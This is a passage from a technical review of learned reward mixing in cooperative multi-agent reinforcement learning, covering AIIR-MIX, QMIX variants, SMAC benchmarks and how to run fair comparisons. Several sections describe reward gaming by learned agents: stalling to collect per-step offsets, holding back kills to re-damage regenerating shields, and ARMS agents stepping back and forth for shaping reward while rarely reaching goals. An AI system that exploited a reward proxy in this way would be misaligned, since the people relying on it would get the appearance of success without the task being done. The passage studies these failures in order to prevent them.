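On every step with r_ex = 0, the mixer applies the same scale a(0) and offset c(0). In a battle, r_ex is usually zero while the two sides walk towards each other, and it can also be zero when a unit retreats or waits for its weapon to reload. Information about the environment reaches the mixer only through r_ex and whatever the attention network has already put into r_in, although Li and colleagues say that the mixer responds to changing conditions in the environment. If novelty should count for less in battle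 than during a search, the mixer can't make that adjustment on steps without a team reward.

In a sparse task with a single success reward of 1, there is even less to learn. The mixer needs only four numbers, a(0), c(0), a(1) and c(1), which a designer could set by hand or include in a sweep. As the second section showed, a positive constant such as c(0) can reward agents for never finishing. If c(0) is negative and losing ends the episode, agents can reduce the total penalty by losing quickly.

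### A higher team reward can lower the combined reward

Suppose the hypernetwork has learned W₁ = 1, W₂ = 1 − 0.2 r_ex, b₁ = 2 and b₂ = r_ex. The mixer then gives an agent these combined rewards:

| | No team reward (r_ex = 0) | Team reward of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| r_in = 5 | 7 | 5 |
| r_in = 1 | 3 | 5 |

When the team scores, an agent with an intrinsic reward of 1 is better off, but an agent with an intrinsic reward of 5 is worse off. If the second agent can keep its intrinsic reward at 5 for ten steps, it collects 70 by preventing the team from scoring, compared with 50 by helping the team score each time.

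The example can be rewritten as a scale of 1 − 0.2 r_ex and an offset of 2 + 0.6 r_ex. Each additional unit of team reward raises the offset by 0.6 but lowers the value of the intrinsic reward by 0.2 r_in. The second effect is larger once r_in exceeds 3. More generally, the combined reward never falls as r_ex rises if

c′(r_ex) + a′(r_ex) r_in ≥ 0

for every pair of rewards the agents can receive, where the primes stand for slopes. If r_in always lies between −R and R, this requires the offset's slope to be at least R times the size of the scale's slope. A designer can check the condition on a grid of values in a few seconds, and it would have caught this example for any R above 3.

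The scale in the example also reaches zero at r_ex = 5. Every agent then gets a reward of exactly 5, whatever it contributed, so the individual rewards disappear on steps where the team has done something worth learning from.

The printed equation allows such a mixer, but there is no evidence that Li and colleagues' trained mixers behaved this way. The paper doesn't plot the mixer's output against r_ex, which would have shown whether they did.

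### Why QMIX's guarantee protects the wrong reward

QMIX's requirement that mixer weights be non-negative doesn't prevent this reversal, because it applies only to the numbers that go through the mixer, which in QMIX are the agents' action values.

The state of the environment enters through the hypernetwork, so the constraint doesn't apply to the state. Rashid and colleagues chose this arrangement because the team value may need to rise or fall with any feature of the state, and they thought passing the state through the monotonic part of the network would be too restrictive. They also left the mixer's biases unconstrained. *MA4DIV* (2024), which uses the same kind of mixer to choose varied search results, argues that biases don't affect how the output responds to each agent's value. With ELU between the layers, a bias can actually change the size of that response, but it can't make the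 response negative.

AIIR-MIX passes r_in through the mixer and sends r_ex to the hypernetwork. Non-negative weights would therefore guarantee that the combined reward never falls as the intrinsic reward rises, but it could still fall as the task reward rises. In the example, both weights are already non-negative for every r_ex from 0 to 5, so taking their absolute values wouldn't change the table. An ELU between the layers wouldn't help either, because its input, r_in W₁ + b₁, is 7 or 3 in the example, and ELU leaves positive numbers unchanged.

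A designer who wants QMIX's protection for the task reward can send both rewards through the mixer and give the state to the hypernetwork:

| Design | Passes through the mixer | Enters through the hypernetwork |
|---|---|---|
| QMIX | Agents' action values | State |
| AIIR-MIX | r_in | r_ex |
| Rearranged reward mixer | r_ex and r_in | State |

With non-negative weights, raising r_ex while everything else stays the same never lowers the rearranged mixer's combined reward. The mixer can also treat a search and a battle differently, because the hypernetwork now takes the state as input. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a longer account of QMIX, uses two-layer hypernetworks with ReLU, which can distinguish situations that a single linear layer can't. The rearranged design is a suggestion based on the comparison above, and none of the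 works discussed here tests it experimentally.

With non-negative weights and ELU's usual settings, a higher r_ex cannot reduce the effect of r_in, because ELU's curve gets steeper or stays straight as its input rises. For example, suppose a hidden unit has weights of 1 and a bias of −3. Raising r_in from 1 to 2 adds about 0.23 to the output when r_ex is 0, but adds 1 when r_ex is 3. Many designers want the opposite, with novelty counting for less when the team is scoring. Using −elu(−x) instead does this because it flattens as its input rises, though it also compresses large team rewards.

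If the hypernetwork's biases depend on the state, they reward agents simply for being in certain states. Subtracting the mixer's output for r_ex = r_in = 0 in the same state removes this extra reward, and raising either input still never lowers the combined reward. This guarantee only covers individual steps, so a mixer that increases with r_ex on each step can still rank whole episodes wrongly, as squaring the rewards did in the second section.

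### What happens when value mixers drop the constraint

To test whether QMIX needs its monotonicity constraint, Hu, Cui and colleagues (2025) removed it in *Beyond Monotonicity* and kept the rest of the architecture the same. They first tried the unconstrained mixer on one-step games for two agents. In one game, the agents earn 12 if both choose action A, −12 if only one does, and 0 otherwise. Standard QMIX learned to avoid A and earned 0. The unconstrained mixer reproduced the whole payoff table, and each agent's own values correctly favoured A.

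Without the constraint, combining each agent's highest-valued action may no longer give the joint action with the highest team value. Q-learning normally needs that highest team value to calculate its training targets. Hu, Cui and colleagues instead used the value of the action the team actually took next, averaged over different numbers of steps.

On three SMAC maps and three football tasks, with five runs each, the method clearly outperformed QMIX and two more flexible value mixers. In football it improved slowly at first and then rose sharply. This version also received a novelty bonus, so it differed from plain QMIX in its mixer, training target and exploration all at once. In preliminary tests, more random exploration had helped the unconstrained mixer but not standard QMIX, which suggests that the changes work best together.

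The paper also offers a theoretical explanation for one-step games, where a mixer can fit every payoff perfectly even though the agents' separate choices miss the best joint action. According to its theorem, such fits are unstable when agents mostly choose the actions they currently prefer, so training moves away from them. But the printed proof can't be right, because it requires the loss to curve downwards at a perfect fit. The loss it analyses is a weighted average of squared errors, which is never negative and is zero at a perfect fit. Each perfect fit is therefore a minimum, where a smooth loss can't curve downwards. The experiments are better evidence that unconstrained value mixers can work.

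*Revisiting Action Factorization for Complex Action Spaces* (2026) still constrains the mixer. Its method, PPO-MIX, uses a hypernetwork to mix the advantages of the separate parts of an action. The weights are kept non-negative so that each part can be chosen separately, but this prevents the mixer from representing some tasks. A large advantage also tends to increase the weight the mixer puts on it, which makes the updates noisier. Because the weights no longer add up to 1, the mixer doesn't meet the conditions of the paper's theorem on valid policy gradients. A reward mixer probably has a similar noise problem if both its scale and its offset rise with r_ex, because it then amplifies a lucky success twice.

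The success of unconstrained value mixers is little evidence that unconstrained reward mixers will work. Training against the environment's reward reveals a value mixer's errors, but a reward mixer's output is part of the training target. If a reward mixer outputs 7 for a step on which the team achieved nothing, the critic learns to predict 7, and its training error doesn't reveal the mistake. Any correction has to come from the way the mixer is trained.

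### Ways to train the mixer

Li and colleagues write that gradient descent updates the mixer through the hypernetwork, but they don't say what loss it minimises. The choice of loss matters more than any detail of the architecture, because some plausible losses lead to a useless reward.

The most obvious loss for training the mixer is the critic's own error. AIIR-MIX trains each critic to make its value estimate match r_total plus the discounted value of the next step. Most implementations treat this target as fixed when they calculate the gradient, so the mixer would receive no gradient and never learn. If the gradient does pass through the target, the mixer can reduce the error by making rewards easier to predict, and the easiest reward to predict is a constant. With all the mixer's weights and biases at zero, r_total is always zero, a critic that always outputs zero is exactly right, and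 no action looks better than any other. Training favors smaller rewards from the start, because halving both r_total and the critic's estimates cuts the squared error to a quarter.

Training the mixer to maximise the combined return fails in the opposite way, because the mixer can raise that return by increasing b₂ without any change in behaviour. Without a limit on its output, it would keep increasing b₂.

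An outer loop like LIRPG's would avoid both failures by training the mixer to raise extrinsic return. A constant reward gives the policy no learning signal, so it can't raise that return.

The earlier example with two equally likely actions, of which only A earns an extrinsic reward, shows how the outer loop can move away from a constant reward. The learning rate is the same, and the mixer outputs m × r_ex, with m starting at zero. If the agent has just tried A, raising m from 0 to 1 would increase the policy parameter by 0.5 and the extrinsic return by about 0.12. If it has just tried B, m makes no difference because r_ex is zero. The outer loop therefore raises m, and the combined reward begins to reflect the task.

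The outer loop doesn't determine the mixer's constant offset while all episodes have the same length, so the offset can drift and cause problems later if episode lengths vary. Subtracting the mixer's output at r_ex = r_in = 0 fixes the constant without hurting the outer loop. A related drift occurs in value mixers. *Dual Ensembled Multiagent Q-Learning with Hypernet Regularizer* reports that the biases generated by QMIX's hypernetworks grow as they absorb overestimated values, and it penalises these biases during training. An outer loop also has the weaknesses of LIRPG and LIIR, which learn nothing before the first success and account for the effect of only one policy update.

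A second ambiguity is that doubling every r_in and halving the scale a leaves the combined reward unchanged, so training determines only their product. The scale can also be negative, since the paper doesn't describe any constraint on the mixer's weights. Li and colleagues plot the intrinsic rewards of individual units and interpret a rise as encouragement, which is right only if the scale was positive at the time. Plotting a(r_ex) r_in as well would avoid this problem.

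AIIR-MIX most likely trains its mixer with an outer loop. Li and colleagues treat the attention network and the mixer as one module, say that they update the intrinsic rewards to maximise extrinsic return, and train an extrinsic critic of the kind LIIR uses for this purpose. But someone who wants to rebuild the method has to guess at several other details:

- The formula for the intrinsic reward uses only the average embedding, while the text says that the agent's own embedding enters the final layer too.
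- The formula for the advantage uses r_ex, although the critics train on r_total. It also swaps the current and next states compared with the paper's own earlier definition, so it looks like a misprint.
- The paper doesn't limit the size of r_in or of the mixer's output.

If a programmer corrects the order of the states in the advantage formula but leaves r_ex in, an agent gets credit for the combined rewards of later steps but not for the combined reward of its current step. An intrinsic reward for an attack would then encourage the moves that led up to the attack but not the attack itself. Using r_total in both places is the sensible reading.

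In stating its goal, the paper also says that when the combined reward is largest, the team has found the policy with the highest extrinsic return. The table above is a counterexample, so the equation doesn't guarantee this, and it has to be a goal for the mixer's training.

### A mixer trained on whole learning runs

Many recent methods learn how to mix values but still add rewards with fixed coefficients. *CORD* (2025), which assigns roles to agents, combines the agents' values with a mixing network but adds its two intrinsic rewards with two fixed coefficients. Hu, Cui and colleagues add their novelty bonus with one fixed coefficient. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Hybrid Intrinsic Reward Model* (2025) combines several intrinsic rewards into one using designer-chosen rules, some of them non-linear, and adds the result to the extrinsic reward.

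*Meta-learning Adaptive Intrinsic Reward Weighting for Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (Ziki, 2025), a master's thesis on single agents, uses a method more similar to AIIR-MIX. Its reward combiner is a small recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step. At each step, the network takes as input the normalised extrinsic and intrinsic rewards and the agent's action, and outputs a coefficient λ between 0 and 1. The agent trains on r_ex + λ r_in, where r_in is a curiosity bonus.

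Ziki trains the combiner with evolution strategies, which need no gradient through the agent's learning. The method adds random noise to the combiner's parameters to make one version and subtracts the same noise to make another. Each version trains a new agent from scratch on the same task, and its score is the total extrinsic reward the agent earned during training. After scoring many pairs, the method ranks the scores and moves the parameters towards the versions that did better.

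This removes the one-update horizon of LIRPG and LIIR, because a benefit that takes thousands of updates to appear still shows up in the final score. A constant or inflated combined reward also can't raise the score, since it counts only extrinsic reward. The drawback is computation. With 50 pairs, a single adjustment of the combiner requires 100 complete training runs, so the method makes sense mainly if the designer can reuse the result on many tasks.

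Ziki tested this kind of reuse by training the combiner on two grid-world tasks, unlocking a door and crossing an empty room. Ziki then used it to train new agents to find a key, open a door and reach a goal in rooms of four sizes, and to unlock a door and pick up an object in a separate task. On every test task, the new agents ended with higher extrinsic returns than agents trained with curiosity bonuses and fixed coefficients, with 30 agents per method. All the tasks belong to the same family of grid worlds, so the result supports reuse on similar tasks but is little evidence for reuse elsewhere.

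The combiner avoids several of the problems in AIIR-MIX's equation. The combined reward is zero when both rewards are zero, so it has no offset that could drift. It never differs from the normalised extrinsic reward by more than the size of r_in, so a limit on r_in gives a value of δ for the bound in the second section. The combiner can still reverse the order of two rewards, because λ depends on r_ex. If the network outputs λ = 1 on a step with r_ex = 0 and r_in = 5, and λ = 0 on a step with r_ex = 1 and the same r_in, the agent gets 5 for the first step and 1 for the second.

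A combiner that remembers past rewards could do things AIIR-MIX's mixer can't, such as lowering λ until the agent has collected enough extrinsic reward and raising it afterwards. Skalse and Abate's result on non-linear trade-offs would not cover such a combiner, because it applies to rewards that depend only on the current step. The agent and its critic would need access to the same memory, or two situations that look identical to them could earn different rewards.

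Evolution strategies would also be fairly easy to extend to a team, because they need only the team's total extrinsic reward, without tracing how each agent's reward affected its policy. Every agent could use the same combiner, with its own r_in and action as inputs. But a complete training run takes longer for a team than for a single agent in a grid world, and the team's total score doesn't show which agent's λ was wrong.

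## Testing whether learned mixing outperforms a weighted sum

The main evidence on learned reward mixing in teams comes from Li and colleagues' experiments on AIIR-MIX, and nobody appears to have published an independent rerun. A designer deciding whether to build a mixer has to examine those experiments closely and will probably need to run a new comparison as well.

### AIIR-MIX on four StarCraft maps

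Li and colleagues used four SMAC maps, where the learning team fights an identical army that the game's built-in AI controls. On 2s3z, each side has two Stalkers, which shoot, and three Zealots, which fight at close range. The 3s5z map has three Stalkers and five Zealots per side, 8m has eight Marines per side, and MMM has one Medivac, two Marauders and seven Marines per side. They kept SMAC's default settings, trained each method with five random seeds, and played 20 test battles after every 5,000 training steps. A battle counted as a win if the team killed every enemy within the time limit.

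AIIR-MIX did best on all four maps. LIIR mastered 8m but learned slowly and performed poorly on the three maps with mixed units. QMIX did well on those three but relatively badly on 8m. QTRAN, another method that combines the agents' values, did well on 2s3z and MMM, but both it and QMIX learned slowly. COMA failed on all the mixed maps. The paper shows learning curves but no table of final scores, so it doesn't give the exact size of AIIR-MIX's lead.

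The curves are also noisy. If a team's true win rate is 50%, an estimate from 20 test battles has a standard error of 11 percentage points. Averaging five runs reduces this to 5 points, not counting any real differences between the trained teams.

Only the comparison with LIIR provides much evidence about mixing, because QMIX and QTRAN use a different kind of learning algorithm and COMA has no intrinsic reward. But LIIR is a fragile baseline. *Constructive Conflict-Driven Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Diversity* (2025) reports that LIIR did poorly on six SMAC maps, including 3s5z, and suggests that LIIR's unconstrained intrinsic rewards make learning unstable. Wu and colleagues found that LIIR was the only method to struggle on 2m_vs_1z, a map with just two Marines. It was also the only method in their tests that collected episodes in parallel, which can change how many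 updates a method makes from the same amount of experience. LIIR is therefore much easier to beat than a well-tuned weighted sum.

### The ablation on 8m and 2s3z

AIIR-MIX differs from LIIR in its attention-based intrinsic reward and in its mixer. Li and colleagues tested each change separately on two maps, which gives four versions:

| | Weighted sum | Learned mixer |
|---|---|---|
| LIIR's intrinsic reward | LIIR | RMIX |
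| Attention-based reward | AIIR | AIIR-MIX |

On 8m, RMIX and AIIR both learned more slowly than LIIR, and only the full AIIR-MIX improved on LIIR. Li and colleagues concluded from the 2s3z results that non-linear mixing was necessary for better performance. They say in the introduction that each part alone beats the baseline, which contradicts the result on 8m.

Li and colleagues explain the slow learning on 8m by the extra complexity of each part. AIIR-MIX has both parts, so their explanation also requires that combining them helps enough to outweigh the added complexity. That may be true, but showing it takes a lot of data. The mixer's gain with the attention reward has to exceed its gain with LIIR's reward, and each gain is a difference between two noisy averages. If final win rates have a standard deviation of 10 points across seeds, then with five seeds per version, the estimated difference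 between the two gains has a 95% margin of error of about 19 points in either direction.

The AIIR-MIX paper doesn't report the coefficient λ in the weighted-sum versions, or whether anyone tuned it. If both versions used LIIR's published value of 0.01, it may have suited one intrinsic reward better than the other, since the two networks can produce outputs on different scales. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Hybrid Intrinsic Reward Model* calls the initial coefficient "critical" in its single-agent experiments. Of the four values tested there, 0.25 worked best on one benchmark and 0.1 on two others. The AIIR-MIX paper doesn't report layer widths either, so readers can't tell whether the four versions had networks of similar size.

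A learned intrinsic reward makes the comparison harder to interpret. Suppose the mixer turns r_ex = 0 and r_in = 5 into a combined reward of 7. A plain sum with λ = 1 gives the same result if the intrinsic reward network outputs 7 instead of 5. If that network also receives r_ex as an input and its output is unbounded, the sum can reproduce any combined reward that the mixer can. AIIR-MIX's mixer might still make a good reward easier to learn, but the experiments don't isolate that effect.

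Li and colleagues also examined one battle on 2s3z in detail. One Zealot's intrinsic reward rose when it fled at low health, and another's fell when it kept attacking with very little health left. These changes are sensible, but they come from the attention network, not the mixer. The Zealots also gave the most attention to each other, which Li and colleagues see as a sign of cooperation. But units of the same type tend to have similar states and actions, so an attention rule that measures similarity would favour them even without cooperation.

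### What SMAC rewards, and why win rate is separate

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (SMAC; Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) sets winning battles as the goal, but its default reward also includes points for partial progress. The team earns 1 point for each hit point of damage it deals, 10 for each kill and 200 for a win. SMAC then rescales these rewards so that a team can earn at most about 20 per battle.

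On 8m, the enemy Marines have 45 hit points each, so the unscaled maximum is 360 for damage, 80 for kills and 200 for winning, or 640 in total. A team that kills seven enemies and then loses earns at least 385 points, or about 12 after scaling. Ranking teams by reward can therefore give a different order from ranking them by win rate. For example, one team might win half its battles and kill seven enemies whenever it loses, while another wins 60% but kills only two when it loses. Without discounting, the first team's average scaled reward is about 16 and the second's is about 13.4.

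An early version of the reward had a worse problem, which Samvelyan described to Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) in *AI Finds A Way*. Some agents fighting Protoss units held back from killing them, because the units' shields recover over time and the agents could earn the reward for damaging them again. A later patch closed this loophole. Both 2s3z and 3s5z have Protoss armies, so anyone who reruns AIIR-MIX on them should check whether their version still has the loophole.

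*Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that return is a better measure than win rate because it is what the agents train to maximise. Its method earned a slightly higher return than QMIX on SMACv2, a later version of the benchmark, but won about as often. Using return is reasonable for comparing two algorithms on a fixed reward. But the default SMAC reward is a proxy for winning, so a mixer that raises return without raising the win rate hasn't made the team better at its real task. An experimenter can report both measures and choose one in advance to decide the comparison.

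SMAC also has a sparse option, which gives a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If every battle ends in a win or a loss, the average undiscounted return is twice the win rate minus 1, so both measures rank methods in the same order.

### What SMACv2 found about the original maps

In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained some agents that could see only their own identity and the current time step. Without seeing enemy positions or anyone's health, these agents could only learn which actions to take at each time step. On 2s3z and 3s5z, they did as well as agents with normal observations when both were trained with MAPPO. A memorised routine is enough because the armies start from the same positions in every battle and the fights unfold in much the same way.

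Ellis and colleagues also tried to predict QMIX's team values after hiding every feature of the battle except the time step. For most of an episode, the error was only 5% to 10% of the average value. However, the timetable agents couldn't learn a good policy on four maps: 5m_vs_6m, 3s5z_vs_3s6z, 6h_vs_8z and corridor, where six Zealots must hold a narrow passage against 24 enemies.

Li and colleagues say that the AIIR-MIX mixer responds to changing conditions. But on maps where a fixed routine wins, such as 2s3z and 3s5z, conditions hardly change from one battle to the next. These maps are therefore poor tests of whether the mixer adapts to new situations, though it might still help the agents find the routine sooner.

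SMACv2 draws the units at random for each battle, varies their starting positions and gives each unit type its own sight and attack range. Agents that followed a fixed timetable instead of observing the battle failed on every map. QMIX and MAPPO won roughly half their battles when the armies were equal in size and very few when 20 units faced 23. An optional harder setting can hide an enemy from every agent except the one that first spotted it. Ellis and colleagues recommend testing on several benchmarks, because a field can overfit to the quirks of a single benchmark.

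### How much room is left on these maps

Samvelyan and colleagues classified 2s3z and 3s5z as easy and described the easy maps as sanity checks for new algorithms. QMIX already won 99% of battles on 2s3z and 97% on 3s5z in 2019. A script that sent the whole team to attack the nearest enemy won 90% on 2s3z. The maps 8m and MMM aren't on the paper's final list of 14, though both are still in the code.

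The most recent results for 3s5z are similar. In *MAGIC* (2026), which used five seeds, QMIX won 92.4% of games, MAPPO 94.1% and the paper's method 97.8%. The gaps were much wider on corridor, where the same three methods won 48.2%, 54.8% and 83.4%. On a SMACv2 map with five Protoss units per side, they won 36.8%, 47.5% and 66.5%.

Current scores for trained teams on the other three maps are harder to find, partly because some researchers now leave out easy maps. *Multi-Agent Cross-Entropy Method with Monotonic Nonlinear Critic Decomposition* (2025), for example, used only hard and very hard maps. *Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework for Efficient Decision Making in Real-Time Strategy Scenarios* (2026) reports win rates of 44% to 54% on 8m, but these are for a rule-based bot and two systems that use language models, so they aren't comparable with scores for teams that train on the map.

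Testing on a nearly solved map can still reveal harm from changes to the reward. *Regime-Conditional Stabilisation of LLM-Augmented Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested extra rewards from a language model on a lightweight copy of 3m, a battle between teams of three Marines. Plain QMIX won 98.8% of battles, leaving little room for improvement. When the language model kept changing the extra rewards during training, the average win rate fell to 96.4% and the spread between runs grew from 0.5 to 4.3 points. Two versions that were more stable won at least 99.8%. A learned mixer also changes the reward during training, so one easy map is worth including to check for similar harm.

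### Setting up a fair comparison

The procedure below is a proposal based on the problems above. Its main test gives every method the same intrinsic reward with a fixed formula, such as a novelty bonus, so that learning the intrinsic reward can't substitute for learning the mixing. A second test can use a learned intrinsic reward, with the same network and settings for every method. The public code for Du, Han and colleagues (2019), *Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in MARL*, runs LIIR on SMAC and is a convenient starting point for the weighted sum.

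Five methods then differ only in how they use that reward:

| Method | Combined reward | Main settings to tune |
|---|---|---|
| Extrinsic only | r_ex | Learning rate, random exploration |
| Fixed sum | r_ex + λ r_in | λ |
| Decaying sum | Same, with λ falling on a schedule | Starting λ, length of decay |
| Adaptive sum | Same, with an outer loop adjusting λ | Starting λ, outer learning rate |
| Learned mixer | A network's output from r_ex and r_in | Output limit, outer learning rate |

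The adaptive sum is the most important comparison for the mixer. If the same outer loop trains both, they differ mainly in how they combine the rewards. Without this comparison, an experimenter could mistake the benefit of automatic tuning for a benefit of non-linear mixing.

Each method, including the extrinsic-only baseline, should get the same number of tuning runs. *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) found that reported improvements for variants of QMIX depended heavily on details of the code. All five methods should therefore share the same optimiser, network sizes, reward scaling and way of collecting episodes. They should also use the same version of the game. *AIR* (2024) describes StarCraft II version 4.10 as easier than 4.6.2, and *Individual Contributions as Intrinsic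 Exploration Scaffolds for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) warns that scores aren't always comparable between versions.

*MARL-BattleGrounds* (2026) is a good example of how to report tuning. Its public record includes every tuning run and its results. Some of its baselines multiply the reward by a constant before learning, but the logs record rewards in the original units, so readers can compare the methods directly.

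The tasks should vary in reward density and team size. SMACv2 has battles with 5, 10 and 20 units per side, and running each with dense and sparse rewards gives six tasks. Corridor would add a task that requires a specific tactic. *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses a harder version of 2s3z in which the enemy has several strategies, so a memorised routine should be less useful.

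The number of seeds depends on how much the runs vary. This table gives the approximate 95% margin of error for the difference between two methods, in percentage points of win rate:

| Seeds per method | Runs vary by 3 points | Runs vary by 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | ±4.4 | ±14.6 |
| 10 | ±2.8 | ±9.4 |
| 30 | ±1.6 | ±5.2 |

Variation here means the standard deviation between seeds. In *MAGIC*, QMIX and MAPPO differ by 1.7 points on 3s5z, with an interval from about −1.8 to 5.2, so five seeds don't show which is better even though the runs varied little. Samvelyan and colleagues recommend plotting the median of five runs with the 25th and 75th percentiles. Those percentiles are the second-lowest and second-highest runs, and they don't give an interval for the difference between methods.

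The final test should use new seeds and many more battles than AIIR-MIX's 20. With 1,000 battles, a 90% win rate has a standard error of about 1 percentage point. The experimenter also has to decide in advance which version of each policy to test. Samvelyan and colleagues reported the highest median from the last 250,000 training steps, which makes every method look a little better than it is.

The comparison takes a lot of computing. Suppose each method gets 18 tuning runs with dense rewards and 18 with sparse rewards on the five-unit battles, then 10 final runs on each of the six tasks. That makes 480 runs across all methods. Samvelyan and colleagues needed 8 to 16 hours per run on an Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti graphics card, so the comparison would take 160 to 320 days on one card. Newer hardware is faster, but SMACv2 experiments often use longer training runs. Tuning only on small teams saves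 computing and tests whether the settings carry over to larger ones. If the designer would retune for each team size in practice, the experiment should include that retuning.

### Which results would favour each method

If the extrinsic-only team does as well as the others, the intrinsic reward isn't worth keeping on that task. A fixed sum is the best choice if it beats extrinsic-only training and no more complex method improves on it by a useful amount. The experimenter should choose that amount beforehand, for example 3 points of win rate. With that threshold, the sum is good enough if the interval for the mixer's gain over it runs from −1 to 2 points. An interval from −8 to 12 is too wide to settle the question, so the experiment needs more seeds.

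A decaying sum would have the advantage if, on most tasks, novelty helps early and hinders learning later. An adaptive sum would do better if the right time to lower λ differs between tasks, or if λ needs to rise again on some tasks. To justify its complexity, the mixer should beat the adaptive sum by more than the chosen amount on several tasks, including some not used for tuning. The experimenter should compare learning speed by computing time as well as by environment steps, because an outer loop adds computation to every update.

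In sparse SMAC battles, r_ex is zero until the last step, so until then AIIR-MIX's equation, as printed, is effectively a weighted sum plus a constant. If the mixer clearly beats a fixed λ on these tasks, it is probably because the mixer changed the coefficient during training or because the constant affected how long the agents fought. Evidence for non-linear mixing therefore has to come mainly from dense tasks, where r_ex changes from step to step.

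If the mixer outperforms the weighted sum on a dense task, one more experiment can test whether it needs to be non-linear. The experimenter records r_ex, r_in and the mixer's output during training, then finds the weighted sum that best fits the output in each stage. New teams train on that sequence of sums, with the same number of seeds. If they match the mixer's win rate, a schedule for λ can replace the network.

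## Checking whether the agents' objective has shifted, and limiting the shift

A learned mixer can beat a weighted sum in every test and still reward something other than the task, because tests measure only the policies that training produced. Longer training, a stronger algorithm or a new map may lead the agents to behaviour that raises the combined reward but lowers the extrinsic reward.

### How the combined reward drifts from the task

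A mixer's output can fall as the team reward rises. In the fifth section's example, this let an agent earn more by keeping the team from scoring. Checking a single step can reveal this fault but not the effect of a constant offset, which depends on how long the episode lasts.

Suppose a mixer adds 0.1 to the reward on every step. A team that wins at step 20, for an extrinsic reward of 10, collects 12 in total, while a team that avoids the enemy until the time limit at step 150 collects 15 without winning. Stalling earns more than winning at step 20 whenever the amount added per step exceeds 10/130, or about 0.077.

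Those totals ignore discounting. With γ = 0.99, winning is worth about 10.1 and stalling 7.8, so this offset doesn't make stalling better than winning. With γ = 0.999, they are worth 11.8 and 13.9, and stalling is better again. A designer who raises γ to suit a long task can therefore make a harmless offset harmful. Without discounting, the best plan is to delay the win until step 150, for a total of 25. The team's win rate would be perfect, and only the average episode length would show the delay.

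Individual rewards cause a different problem, because they can give teammates conflicting interests. Suppose two agents each choose whether to attack or scout. The team earns 10 if both attack, 6 if only one does and 2 if neither does. The mixer adds 5 to the reward of any agent that scouts, so an agent's combined reward is:

| | Teammate attacks | Teammate scouts |
|---|---|---|
| Agent attacks | 10 | 6 |
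| Agent scouts | 11 | 7 |

Scouting is better whatever the teammate does, so both agents scout and the team reward drops from 10 to 2. Each agent gets a combined reward of 7 when both could have had 10, so the mixer has turned a team task into a prisoner's dilemma.

Böhmer, Rashid and Whiteson (2019), in *Exploration with Unreliable Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that agents in a collaborative task should all receive the same reward, so that their incentives don't diverge. Their agents' novelty estimates differ, so the method gives every agent the largest one. In the example, both agents would then receive the 5 if either of them scouts. Both would do best when one scouts and the other attacks, which gives a team reward of 6. Sharing the bonus halves the loss, but a bonus of 5 is still too large for this task.

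An individual reward can fall because a teammate does well. *Speaking the Language of Teamwork* (2025) trains individual rewards for a rescue task from a language model's rankings. In one episode, an agent lost reward when its teammate made significant progress and it did nothing special itself. This penalty discourages laziness, and because the reward is potential-based, the penalty should cancel out over a full episode. If the reward were added as a plain bonus instead, the penalty would give the agent a reason to hold its teammate back.

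A learned reward and the agents' policies can reinforce each other's errors, because the agents' behaviour supplies the data that trains the reward, and the reward then shapes their behaviour. If the agents keep repeating a few actions, the reward network learns little about anything else.

### ARMS, where a high reward hid a failure

In *ARMS*, Abboud and Gal (2026) found this kind of feedback in a team. ARMS completely replaces the original reward with the output of a network that takes one agent's observation and action. That agent trains on the network's output, and the original reward is used only to compare stretches of experience.

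Training alternates between two phases. In the first, the agents learn from the current version of the network while ARMS stores segments of 16 steps. In the second, ARMS draws pairs of segments and trains the network to give a higher total to the one that earned more original reward. If the network's totals are 1 and 0, it predicts with 73% probability that the segment with the higher total earned more, and training corrects the network if that segment actually earned less. The printed formulas favour the segment that earned less, which must be a misprint, so anyone rebuilding ARMS should swap the two segments in the formulas.

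The design relies on a theorem about how rewards rank trajectories. If two rewards rank all of an agent's possible trajectories in the same order when its teammates' policies are fixed, the agent has the same best policies under both. If this holds for every agent and every choice of teammates' policies, the two games have the same Nash equilibria.

The theorem requires deterministic transitions, meaning that the same joint action in the same state always has the same result. Without randomness, choosing a policy amounts to choosing a trajectory, so only how the trajectories rank matters. With randomness, the sizes of the rewards matter too. Suppose an agent can take a certain reward of 3 or gamble on an even chance of 5 or nothing. The certain reward is better, because the gamble averages 2.5. Squaring the rewards keeps the three outcomes in the same order but makes the gamble better, because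 it now averages 12.5 and the certain reward is 9.

A teammate that chooses its actions at random creates the same kind of gamble, even in a deterministic environment. The proof wrongly assumes that the agent's problem is deterministic whenever its teammates' policies are fixed. It works only if both the environment and the teammates' policies are deterministic. In the experiments, the agents' policies gave each action a probability, so they didn't meet this condition during training.

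ARMS also only approximates the equal ranking that the theorem assumes. It compares segments of 16 steps, while the experiments mostly released the original reward every 20 steps. About a fifth of segments would contain no reward in that case, and nearly half would contain none with a 30-step delay.

Abboud and Gal tested ARMS on a path-finding task with 8, 16 or 32 agents on a 20 × 20 map. Each agent had to reach a goal without blocking the others, and then received a new goal. A planner marked a route, and the agent received a reward of 0.01 for every marked cell it entered. The researchers made this reward sparse by giving it in batches.

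ARMS looked very successful when measured by the original reward. With 16 agents and IPPO, a version of MAPPO without the centralised critic, it accumulated 2,156 units of that reward over training, compared with 1,307 for potential-based shaping and 1,213 for training without shaping. ARMS had no advantage when the original reward was dense.

But the agents were hardly reaching their goals. They had learned to step back and forth, which earned the small reward about half the time. The table gives the number of goals that the whole team reached per step, at two settings of a coefficient that keeps the agents' actions varied:

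| Algorithm and team size | Low exploration (0.023) | High exploration (0.35) |
|---|---|---|
| IPPO, 8 agents | 0.002 | 0.034 |
| IPPO, 16 agents | 0.002 | 0.031 |
| IPPO, 32 agents | 0.010 | 0.118 |
| MAPPO, 8 agents | 0.003 | 0.005 |
| MAPPO, 16 agents | 0.006 | 0.044 |
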